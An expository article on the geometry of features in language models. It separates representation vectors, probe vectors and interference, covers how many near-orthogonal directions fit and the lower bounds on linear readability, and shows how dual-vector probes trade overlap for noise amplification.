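# Must features in language models be orthogonal?

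## What does it mean to say that two features are orthogonal?

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and many properties of the text, called features, seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, one direction might correspond to text about cats and another to cheerful text. Two features are orthogonal if their directions are at right angles. This matters in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. Researchers there use directions to find, read and change features, and right angles would let them work with one feature without affecting another.

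### Vectors, features and angles

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For a given input, each layer holds a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector, written $h$. In current models $d$ is in the thousands; a toy layer with $d = 2$ might hold $h = (1.3, 0.4)$. The activation vector depends on context as well as the word. The word "bank" always enters a model as the same list of numbers, but *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) explains that later layers can build one vector for it when it appears near "loan" and a different one when it appears near "river".

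A feature is a property of the input that has a numerical value, written $z_i$ for feature $i$. The feature "about cats" might be 1 for a page on cat care, 0.5 for a novel with a cat in it, and 0 for a tax form. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

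The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, the inner product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, the inner product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so the vectors are orthogonal. Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1, so they are not orthogonal. If masculine words move $h$ one way along an axis and feminine words move it the other way, a single number records where a word falls on that axis.

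### Storing a feature and reading it

Linear representation is a claim about how a layer stores features. It says that the activation vector is a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_i z_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$, the representation vector of feature $i$, is what the layer adds in proportion to that feature's value. Take $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. A text that is entirely about cats and mildly happy, with values 1 and 0.5, then gives $h = (1, 0) + (0.3, 0.4) = (1.3, 0.4)$.

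Linear readability is a claim about getting the values back out. It says that for each feature there is one probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $h$ lands within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$, for every input under consideration. (Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility.) When linear representation holds as well, the reading is

$$\text{estimate of } z_i = b_i \cdot h = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

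The term with $j = i$ should equal $z_i$. Every other term is an error proportional to $b_i \cdot a_j$, which is called the interference of feature $j$ with the reading of feature $i$. Suppose someone uses the cat representation vector as the cat probe, so that $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$. The reading on the text above is then 1.3, but the true value is 1. The extra 0.3 is the happiness of the text, 0.5, times the interference, 0.6. Negative interference would have pushed the reading below 1. The definitions don't require $b_{\text{cat}}$ to equal $a_{\text{cat}}$, so another probe might do better.

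Storing a feature and reading it are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other. *Toy Models of Superposition*, an influential 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that Garg and colleagues quote, infers reading from storing on the ground that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step. Two more terms help explain why the properties are separate. Inputs are $k$-sparse if no input has more than $k$ features active at once. For example, a model might track a hundred thousand features, of which any one sentence involves at most twenty. Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions.

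Suppose three features in two dimensions have representation vectors $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active at a time. This is superposition with 1-sparse inputs, and linear representation holds by construction. Anyone who knows the set-up can recover the active feature exactly by checking which of three lines $h$ lies on, but a linear probe cannot recover it exactly. The three vectors sum to zero, so any probe's inner products with them also sum to zero. A perfect probe for one feature would need inner products of 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1, so at least one of the three must be off by a third or more.

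The reverse case is simpler still. Let a layer store a single feature $z$ as $h = (z, z^2)$. The probe $(1, 0)$ reads $z$ without error, yet $h$ moves along a parabola as $z$ grows, and no fixed vector $a$ gives $h = z a$. (One could rescue linear representation by counting $z^2$ as a second feature, which shows how much depends on the list of features one starts with.)

Garg and colleagues also quantify the difference. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows in proportion to $k$ if any decoding method is allowed, and in proportion to $k^2$ if the decoding must be linear.

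### Three conditions that share a name

Since each feature has two vectors, "the cat direction" is ambiguous. A researcher who adds a vector to a model's activations to make it talk about cats uses something like $a_{\text{cat}}$, while one who trains a linear classifier to detect text about cats gets something like $b_{\text{cat}}$. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, contain both. The encoder weights compute each feature's value, and the decoder weights add its vector back in. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors often differ, and Garg and colleagues report some confusion over which set holds the "true" feature vectors.

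"Features are orthogonal" can therefore mean any of the following, for two different features $i$ and $j$:

- **Orthogonal representation vectors:** $a_i \cdot a_j = 0$. What the layer adds for one feature is at a right angle to what it adds for the other.
- **Orthogonal probe vectors:** $b_i \cdot b_j = 0$. The two directions along which someone reads the features are at a right angle.
- **Zero interference:** $b_i \cdot a_j = 0$ and $b_j \cdot a_i = 0$. Each probe ignores what the layer adds for the other feature. If each probe also gives exactly 1 on its own feature's representation vector, the two sets of vectors are biorthogonal.

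Only the quantity in the last condition appears in the formula for a reading. Two features can therefore interfere even when their representation vectors are orthogonal. Suppose that $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$, and that a classifier trained on mostly cheerful cat stories has learned $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0.5)$. Each unit of happiness then adds half a unit to the cat reading. Garg and colleagues draw the opposite case, also with cats and happiness, in which the representation vectors overlap but the interference is zero.

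The conditions are equivalent if $a_i = b_i$ for every feature. Anyone who speaks of *the* direction of a feature is in effect assuming this, usually without saying so.

Each condition also has an exact form and a near form. Exact orthogonality means an inner product of zero, and at most $d$ nonzero vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal. Near-orthogonality means a cosine whose absolute value is at most some bound $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.05$, the angle can be anywhere from about 87 to 93 degrees, and many more than $d$ directions can fit. Svozil asks that the tolerance be fixed before comparing the vectors. This is sensible because "almost orthogonal" is hard to refute without a number attached. A small cosine does not guarantee small interference, because interference is an inner product and scales with the lengths of the vectors. For example, a probe of length 10 and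 a representation vector of length 1, at a cosine of 0.05, interfere by 0.5.

### What authors have claimed

Published statements of the claim differ on all of these points. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, report that in a model's unembedding space, concepts with unrelated meanings tend "to be represented as almost orthogonal vectors". This space contains one output vector for each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. In its last step, the model scores a candidate next token by the inner product of that token's output vector with the final activation vector. A concept's direction in this space is a difference of output vectors, such as "king" minus "queen" for gender. The inner product of that difference with the final activation vector gives the log-odds of "king" over "queen", so the difference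 acts as a probe. Although the paper uses the word "represented", its claim is therefore closest to the claim that probe vectors are nearly orthogonal, and it covers only pairs of unrelated concepts.

Jiang and colleagues instead prove that the output-vector difference for one concept is exactly orthogonal to the change in the activation vector when the context settles the other concept, which means zero interference. To show that two output-vector differences are orthogonal to each other, they also assume that each concept has the same direction in the output vectors as in the activations, so that $a_i = b_i$ up to length.

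Garg and colleagues report the claim in its most familiar form, that "(unrelated) features are represented as orthogonal directions". This describes exact orthogonality between representation vectors, and the brackets leave open whether it covers all pairs of features or only unrelated ones. They cite Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), *Projecting Assumptions*, for the claim, but the assumptions that Hindupur and colleagues derive for the common types of SAE concern separability rather than orthogonality. For an SAE with the standard ReLU activation function, for instance, the assumption is that a flat boundary can divide the activations for one concept from those for the others. Two tight clusters of activations only 30 degrees apart can meet that condition.

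A third version comes from work on steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls any two feature directions that are not orthogonal "entangled", and says that only directions with an inner product of exactly zero "can be changed independently". The same unit vector both adds and measures a feature, so the three conditions become one, which applies to every pair of features. In the toy example with $a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, adding one unit of $a_{\text{cat}}$ raises the happiness reading along $a_{\text{happy}}$ by 0.6, so the two directions are entangled. Braun presents orthogonality as an ideal that real models rarely meet in full.

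The linear representation hypothesis is the usual name for the idea that models store features linearly, but only some definitions of it restrict the angles between features. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues say the hypothesis holds when an activation vector is a sparse sum of unit-length vectors, there are far more of these vectors than dimensions, and no two of them have an inner product larger in absolute value than a small $\varepsilon$. The last condition requires every pair of representation vectors to be nearly orthogonal, including those for "cat" and "kitten". They include it because a linear readout could not otherwise recover the active concepts reliably. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of vision models, adopts the same three conditions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*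 (2025) defines the hypothesis only as the claim that activations are linear combinations of vectors, and treats superposition as a separate hypothesis.

### Unrelated in what sense?

Where a statement covers only unrelated features, its content depends on what "unrelated" means, and at least three meanings are in use.

In the everyday sense, two features are orthogonal if people judge them to be unrelated in meaning. For example, "about cats" seems unrelated to "written in French" but obviously related to "about dogs".

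Two features can be statistically independent in the data. If 10% of texts are about cats and 30% are happy, the features are independent only if 3% of texts are both. If 6% are both, the features are dependent, even if their meanings are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues begin with "semantically unrelated" concepts, but for their theorem they define unrelated concepts as ones separated in a graph of statistical dependencies. The theorem is therefore about how often concepts occur together, although the observation they set out to explain is about meaning.

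Calling two features orthogonal can also mean that one can change while the other stays the same. Gender and language are orthogonal in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "Is a cat" and "is an animal" are not, because nothing is a cat without being an animal.

The same two features can be orthogonal in one of these senses but not in another. Gender and profession can vary separately, since people of any gender can do any job, but they are correlated in text. Braun recalls the word-embedding result in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are closely related in meaning, yet they are exactly independent over the numbers from 1 to 6, where half are divisible by 2, a third by 3, and a sixth by both. If two yes-or-no features are independent, and neither is always present or always absent,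 then they can also vary separately, because all four combinations must occur in the data. The converse is false, since gender and profession can vary separately but are correlated.

Orthogonal concepts need not be unrelated. Costa and colleagues, paraphrasing earlier work by Park and colleagues, define a "conditional orthogonality" for concepts arranged in a hierarchy, in which concepts at different levels must be exactly orthogonal but concepts at the same level may overlap. For example, "animal" must be orthogonal to its subcategory "dog", while the directions for "dog" and "cat" may partly overlap.

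The usual claim is that unrelated features have orthogonal directions. The converse, that features with orthogonal directions are unrelated, needs its own argument, and Svozil rejects it. He says that two orthogonal directions produce no cross-talk when read by inner product, but that this does not make the concepts "logically unrelated, statistically independent in the data, or causally independent inside the model". Causal independence is a further sense of "unrelated", and means that changing one feature inside the network does not alter what later layers do with the other.

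## Why expect orthogonality, and how many near-orthogonal directions fit?

The usual case for orthogonality assumes that a feature's probe vector is the same as its representation vector. If every vector also has length 1, the reading of feature $i$ becomes

$$a_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \cos\theta_{ij},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $a_i$ and $a_j$. If the features can vary separately, the error vanishes on every input only when every cosine is zero, so anything that rewards accurate readings also rewards right angles.

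*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds this assumption into small networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks decode with the transpose of the encoding matrix, so each feature has the same direction for encoding and decoding. This choice is partly for convenience, because it avoids the question of which direction really belongs to a feature. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the transpose of an orthonormal matrix is its inverse, so decoding would be perfect if the directions were exactly orthogonal. With more features than dimensions, they expect "almost-orthogonal directions", which make one active feature look like slight activity in many others. They argue that a model can tolerate these errors when features are sparse, because few other features are active to interfere and an activation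 function can filter out small errors.

The argument depends on its assumption, since a separate probe vector can sometimes cancel an overlap between feature directions. The assumption is still a natural default, and near-orthogonal directions are easy to find in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Why thousands of dimensions help

A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 exactly orthogonal features. In a $d$-dimensional space, the squared cosines between any unit vector and $d$ orthogonal unit vectors sum to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem, so another vector can't be orthogonal to all $d$ of them.

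The new vector can, however, spread its overlap evenly across the axes. In two dimensions this doesn't help much, because the vector is still at 45 degrees to both axes, with a cosine of 0.71. In 4,096 dimensions, the vector whose coordinates are all 1/64 is at 89.1 degrees to every axis, with a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016.

Random directions come close to this without being designed to. If a fair coin flip sets each coordinate of a vector to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, the vector has length exactly 1. The cosine between two such vectors is the average of $d$ independent random signs. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is again 1/64 for $d = 4{,}096$. Features in a language model could therefore end up nearly orthogonal even if training did nothing to separate them.

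Training could not do much better on average, either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof that also covers separate probe vectors. Put every inner product $b_i \cdot a_j$ into an $m \times m$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of features, and suppose that each probe gives exactly 1 on its own feature. The diagonal then sums to $m$. The rank of the matrix (its number of independent rows) is at most $d$, because every entry is an inner product of $d$-dimensional vectors. For a matrix of rank at most $d$, the square of the diagonal sum is at most $d$ times the sum of all the squared entries, so the squared entries sum to at least $m^2/d$. Removing the $m$ ones on the diagonal and averaging over the rest gives

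$$\text{average squared interference} \;\ge\; \frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}.$$

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of this floor is 0.0156. Random directions that serve as their own probes have an average squared interference of $1/d$, only 0.4% above the floor. Borobia and colleagues conclude that being close to the floor is no evidence that learned features are arranged efficiently, since an unstructured set is also close to it.

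### Counting near-orthogonal directions

A standard deviation describes a typical pair, but near-orthogonality with bound $\mu$ requires every pair to have a cosine below $\mu$ in absolute value. A million directions form about 500 billion pairs, so even very rare exceptions matter. Garg and colleagues deal with them by a standard argument about the random-sign vectors. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives for any one pair

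$$\Pr\big(|\cos\theta_{ij}| \ge \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of directions, so the chance that any pair's cosine reaches $\mu$ is less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If $m$ is at most $e^{d\mu^2/4}$, this bound is at most 1, so the chance is less than 1. Some sequence of coin flips must therefore give $m$ directions whose pairwise cosines are all below $\mu$.

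For $d = 4{,}096$, the formula gives:

| Bound on the cosine, $\mu$ | Smallest angle allowed | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | 12 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of near-orthogonal directions is exponential in $d$, so doubling $d$ squares it. It is also extremely sensitive to $\mu$. Raising $\mu$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the smallest allowed angle by only about six degrees, but increases the count from several times $d$ to more features than anyone could list.

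The argument only counts the directions that coin-flipping is sure to produce, so the top row looks absurdly low when the 4,096 coordinate axes are already exactly orthogonal. A deliberate construction does far better. It divides 3,721 of the coordinates into 61 blocks of 61 and uses arithmetic modulo 61. Each quadratic $f(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$ gets a vector with the entry $1/\sqrt{61}$ at position $f(x)$ of block $x$, for every $x$ from 0 to 60, and zeros elsewhere. Each vector has length 1. Because 61 is prime, two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of $x$, so their vectors have a cosine of at most 2/61, or 0.033. There are $61^3 = 226{,}981$ quadratics, so the construction fits that many vectors into 4,096 dimensions.

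Near-orthogonality also extends to features that need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) find that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs a two-dimensional subspace. They call two subspaces near-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an inner product above a small threshold with any unit vector in the other, and they prove upper and lower bounds on how many such subspaces fit.

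These counts show how many near-orthogonal directions fit, but features stored along them may still be unreadable, because small overlaps add up. Suppose a text has twenty active features, each with a value of 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with some absent feature. The absent feature then reads as 2, twice what it would read if it were fully present on its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, makes the general point that even when every pair of directions is well separated, the features may not be recoverable from their sum.

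### From directions to readable features

To turn a bound on cosines into a bound on errors, Garg and colleagues consider $k$-sparse inputs whose feature values lie between −1 and 1. Each active feature disturbs a reading by less than $\mu$, so the total error is less than $k\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps it below the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the random-sign count shows that

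$$d \approx \frac{4k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln m$$

dimensions are enough. For a fixed tolerance, this is of order $k^2 \log m$. The square appears because errors from $k$ features can add up, so doubling $k$ means halving the cosines. Random cosines shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

A cleverer choice of vectors, or separate probes, might conceivably avoid the square. The main result that Garg and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory is that it can't. Any linear readout that works on all $k$-sparse inputs needs at least on the order of

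$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, whatever the representation vectors and probes are. This nearly matches the upper bound.

The proof depends on finding one probe that too many features interfere with. Suppose $2k$ other features each interfere with the reading of feature $i$ by more than $\varepsilon/k$ in absolute value. At least $k$ of these interferences have the same sign, so an input with exactly those $k$ features active gives an error above $\varepsilon$, and the readout fails. The remaining step is to show that such a probe must exist when $d$ is too small.

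The proof uses a theorem of Noga Alon about matrices close to the identity. If an $n \times n$ matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than $\eta$ in absolute value, its rank must be at least on the order of $\log n / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$. The matrix of inner products $b_i \cdot a_j$ has rank at most $d$, and after a small rescaling its diagonal is 1. If its rank is below Alon's bound with $\eta$ around $\varepsilon/k$, some off-diagonal entry must be at least $\eta$ in absolute value. This gives only one interfering pair, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem separately to every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features. If $d$ is below the stated order, each group contains an interfering pair.

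We can now draw a graph with a point for each feature, joining two points if either feature interferes with the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Every group of $m/(4k+1)$ points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, a graph with too few lines must contain a large group of points with no lines between them, so this graph has at least $2km$ lines. Each line represents at least one interference larger than $\varepsilon/k$, and these are spread over $m$ probes, so some probe has at least $2k$ of them.

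Shi and colleagues state the bound for tolerances below 0.5 and for $k$ no larger than the order of $\log m$. The tolerance must also exceed $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.2 for twenty active features out of a million. The bound contains an unspecified constant that depends on the tolerance, so it shows how the required number of dimensions grows but doesn't give a minimum for a particular model.

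### Do thresholds and non-linear decoders help?

Many features are yes-or-no properties, so a probe may not need to recover their exact values. It would be enough for the reading to exceed a threshold when the feature is present and stay at or below it otherwise. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies in this case. If each probe is scaled to give 1 on its own feature, the threshold must be below 1 for the probe to detect that feature when it appears alone. If $k$ other features each add more than $1/k$, their total exceeds 1, so the reading is above the threshold on an input that contains them but lacks the probe's own feature.

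Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't change this, because an increasing function can't reorder the readings. If the output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, some threshold on the original linear reading does too. The limit therefore applies to a single neuron in the next layer. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) also applies it to the encoders of standard SAEs.

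Decoders that do more computation can avoid the factor of $k^2$. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. One of its standard methods, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. With a suitable set of representation vectors, such as a random one, this recovers every $k$-sparse input exactly from a number of dimensions of order $k\log(m/k)$. For $k = 20$ and $m = 10^6$, ignoring constants, this is about 216, compared with about 5,500 for $k^2\log m$. However, basis pursuit has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a fixed probe vector doesn't do. Vompa suggests that a transformer could decode in stages over several layers and so use features that a single linear probe can't read.

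The choice of representation vectors still matters when the decoder is non-linear. Shi and colleagues show that good separation isn't sufficient, using the same three vectors at 120 degrees that a linear probe failed on earlier. An input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can still help despite the result on activation functions. Shi and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features that share one dimension with opposite representation vectors, so that $h = z_1 - z_2$. Applying a ReLU to $h$ recovers the first feature and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second, except when both are active and $h$ is zero. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000. The ReLU readings then account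 for about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading accounts for half. This is consistent with the lower bound, under which a readout fails if it is wrong on even one allowed input.

### Worst case and typical case

How much the square matters in practice depends on whether a model has to handle every combination of features. With a million features, at most twenty active at once, and a tolerance of 0.5 (just enough to tell a present feature from an absent one), the random-sign guarantee requires cosines below 0.025. It doesn't cover even two such directions in 4,096 dimensions, and it needs about 88,000 dimensions to cover a million.

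That figure comes from one particular proof and isn't a minimum. The quadratics from earlier, taken modulo 101, give 1,030,301 vectors in $101^2 = 10{,}201$ dimensions with no pairwise cosine above 2/101. Twenty active features then cause an error of at most 0.4, so about 10,200 dimensions are enough for the same worst-case guarantee.

Typical inputs cause much less interference. With the same million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, suppose twenty features are active, each with a value of 1, and are chosen without regard to their directions. The errors they add to another feature's reading have random signs and largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}/64$, or about 0.07, so the tolerance of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations.

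An adversary who could see the directions could choose features that interfere more than a random set would. Of a million random vectors, the twenty closest in direction to a given probe have cosines of about 0.068 with it. A text containing only those twenty features gives a reading of about 1.35 for a feature that is absent. Such texts exist for every probe, but there are roughly $10^{101}$ ways to choose twenty features from a million, and almost none of them produce a false reading this large.

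Vompa makes the typical case precise. For a fixed set of $k$ active features, random directions and no noise, all $m$ readings fall within the tolerance with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The number of dimensions required grows with $k$ rather than $k^2$, because independent errors accumulate like $\sqrt{k}$. In the running example, about 3,060 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance that all million readings are within tolerance. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of any failure is at most about 1.5 in 100,000. Vompa's simulations, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, suggest that the formula somewhat overestimates the number of dimensions needed.

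This is reassuring about ordinary linear probes, but it assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training doesn't guarantee this, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions because they usually appear in the same texts. The overlap does little harm in those texts, since both features are present. But in a text about Christmas in July, it raises the reading for December, which is absent. The worst case matters more for a monitor that has to work on unusual or adversarial inputs than for a probe that only needs good average accuracy.

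### A limit on numbers, not angles

The lower bound limits how many features a layer can make readable for a given $d$, $k$ and tolerance, but it doesn't imply that their representation vectors are nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues explain this with a simpler proof that fails. It would show that any sufficiently large set of vectors in $d$ dimensions includes one that overlaps noticeably with $k$ others, and conclude that the feature it represents can't be read within the tolerance. That conclusion follows if each feature's probe is its own representation vector, but not if the probes are separate, because the reading then depends on $b_i \cdot a_j$ rather than $a_i \cdot a_j$. The working proof therefore has to bound $b_i \cdot a_j$.

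*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many near-orthogonal directions a language model's activation space can support, using the embedding matrix, which holds one input vector per token, as a measurable proxy. It assumes that models encode features as near-orthogonal directions. Without that assumption, the estimate only counts directions, and a model whose representation vectors overlap heavily could still have readable features.

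## What does linear readability require, if not orthogonality?

A reading depends on the representation vectors only through their inner products with the probes, $b_i \cdot a_j$. Garg and colleagues therefore treat linear readability as a requirement on the table of these products, with one row per probe and one column per representation vector. The table must be close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

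How close the matrix must be to the identity depends on the inputs. Suppose at most $k$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The worst input for a probe activates the features that interfere with it most, with signs that make the errors add up. If the input lacks feature $i$, the worst-case error is the sum of the $k$ largest absolute interferences in row $i$. If the input contains feature $i$ at full strength, the worst-case error is the sum of the $k-1$ largest, plus the distance of the diagonal entry from 1. Feature $i$ is readable within $\varepsilon$ exactly when both sums are below $\varepsilon$.

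Neither sum contains $a_i \cdot a_j$ or $b_i \cdot b_j$, so two representation vectors can point in similar directions, and so can two probe vectors.

### Exact readings for up to d features

Suppose a layer stores no more than $d$ features and their representation vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Exact probes then exist whatever the angles are. To build the probe for feature $i$, take $a_i$ and subtract its projection onto the space that the other representation vectors span. The remainder $r_i$ is at right angles to all the others, and linear independence guarantees that it isn't zero. Its inner product with $a_i$ is $\|r_i\|^2$, so the probe

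$$b_i = \frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|^2}$$

gives 1 on its own feature's representation vector and 0 on every other. Probes built this way are the dual vectors of the representation vectors, and the two sets are biorthogonal.

One matrix formula gives all the dual vectors. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors $a_i$, and let $G = A^\top A$ be their Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products $a_i \cdot a_j$. This matrix is invertible exactly when the representation vectors are linearly independent, and the dual vectors are then the columns of $B = A G^{-1}$, because $B^\top A = G^{-1} A^\top A = I$.

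If each feature's probe can differ from its representation vector, recovering the active features only requires their Gram matrix to be invertible. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) states a common, stricter view, that recovery depends on the Gram matrix being close to diagonal. This is right if each feature's probe is its own representation vector, because each entry of the Gram matrix is then one probe's reading of one feature's vector.

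Two features in a plane show what the dual vectors look like. Let the representation vectors be $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, each of length 1. The conditions $b_1 \cdot a_1 = 1$ and $b_1 \cdot a_2 = 0$ leave only one choice for the first probe, and the second follows in the same way:

$$b_1 = \left(1, -\frac{\cos\theta}{\sin\theta}\right), \qquad b_2 = \left(0, \frac{1}{\sin\theta}\right).$$

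Both probes have length $1/\sin\theta$. For the cat and happiness vectors used earlier, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the probes are $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.25)$. The text that was entirely about cats and mildly happy had the activation vector $(1.3, 0.4)$. The new cat probe gives $1.3 - 0.3 = 1$ and the happiness probe gives 0.5, both correct. Using $a_{\text{cat}}$ itself as the probe gave 1.3.

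Garg and colleagues draw this arrangement for cats and happiness, with an acute angle between the representation vectors and an obtuse angle between the two probes. In the numerical example, the cosine is 0.6 between the representation vectors and −0.6 between the probes.

With $m > d$ features, exact readout of all inputs is impossible, because it requires the table to be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$, and the table has rank at most $d$. Sparsity alone doesn't help, because exact readout of inputs with a single active feature already requires the table to be the identity, so some readout error must also be tolerated.

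Separate probes are still useful in this case. A probe has $d$ adjustable coordinates, so it can usually give 1 on its own feature and exactly 0 on any $d-1$ others. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, a probe for "Christmas" could give 0 on "December" and up to 4,094 other features, and rely on sparsity for the rest. But each feature it cancels makes the probe longer.

### What overlap costs

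Probe length matters when the activation vector contains something besides the listed features. Write

$$h = \sum_j z_j a_j + n,$$

where the coordinates of the noise vector $n$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. An exact probe then reads $z_i + b_i \cdot n$. The variance of a weighted sum of independent terms is the sum of the squared weights times their variance, so the error in the reading has variance $\sigma^2 \|b_i\|^2$. With orthogonal representation vectors of length 1, the dual vectors also have length 1 and the variance is $\sigma^2$. The factor $\|b_i\|^2$ is therefore the cost of overlap.

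The dual vector is the shortest exact probe. Any other exact probe is the dual vector plus a vector orthogonal to every representation vector, which makes the probe longer without changing its readings.

For two features the factor is $1/\sin^2\theta$, or $1/(1 - \cos^2\theta)$. A cosine of 0.9 gives $1/0.19$, about 5.3. For more features, multiplying out $B^\top B$ gives $G^{-1}$, so the squared lengths of the probes are the diagonal entries of the inverse Gram matrix. If $m$ unit vectors all have the same positive cosine $\rho$ with one another, that works out to

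$$\|b_i\|^2 = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho + m\rho}\right).$$

| Cosine between every pair | Variance factor, 2 features | Variance factor, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

Going from two features to a hundred less than doubles the variance in every row, and the factor never exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$, however many features there are. The factor is bounded because a probe can ignore what the features share. For example, when $\rho = 0.9$, each feature can consist of the same shared component, of squared length 0.9, and a private component of squared length 0.1 at right angles to everything else. A probe that reads only the private component uses a signal with a tenth of the original squared length, so the noise variance grows by a factor of ten. Adding more features with their own private components doesn't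 increase it further.

Pairwise cosines can also understate how much exact probes amplify noise. The length of $b_i$ is the reciprocal of the distance from $a_i$ to the span of the other representation vectors, and $a_i$ can be close to that span without being close to any one of those vectors. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, which no linear probe could read exactly, this distance is zero, although no cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. If we tilt them slightly out of their plane, so that the cosines become −0.49, exact probes exist but multiply the noise variance by about 17, which is more than three times the factor for a pair of features with a cosine of 0.9.

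The same calculation shows that the "Christmas" probe can usefully cancel only a limited number of features. If the representation vectors are random, cancelling $q$ of them leaves about $1 - q/d$ of the squared length of $a_i$. Cancelling 2,048 in a 4,096-dimensional layer roughly doubles the noise variance. Cancelling 4,095 leaves a single dimension and makes the probe about 64 units long. Its inner product with any remaining feature is then typically around 1, as large as its response to its own feature. It therefore makes sense to cancel only the features that would interfere most.

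*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses "noise" for every signal of no interest, including brain processes that nobody is studying. In a language model, noise in this sense is every feature missing from the researcher's list, even though the activations are a fixed function of the input. Assuming independent coordinates of equal variance is a simplification, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

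An exact probe can amplify noise, so it isn't always the most accurate one. Reading the cat feature with $a_{\text{cat}}$ adds 0.6 times the happiness value to the result. If the mean square of that value is $v$ and the noise is unrelated to it, the average squared error is $0.36v + \sigma^2$. The dual vector removes the happiness term but has an average squared error of $1.56\sigma^2$, so it is more accurate only if $v$ is greater than about $1.56\sigma^2$.

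### Why a trained probe is neither vector

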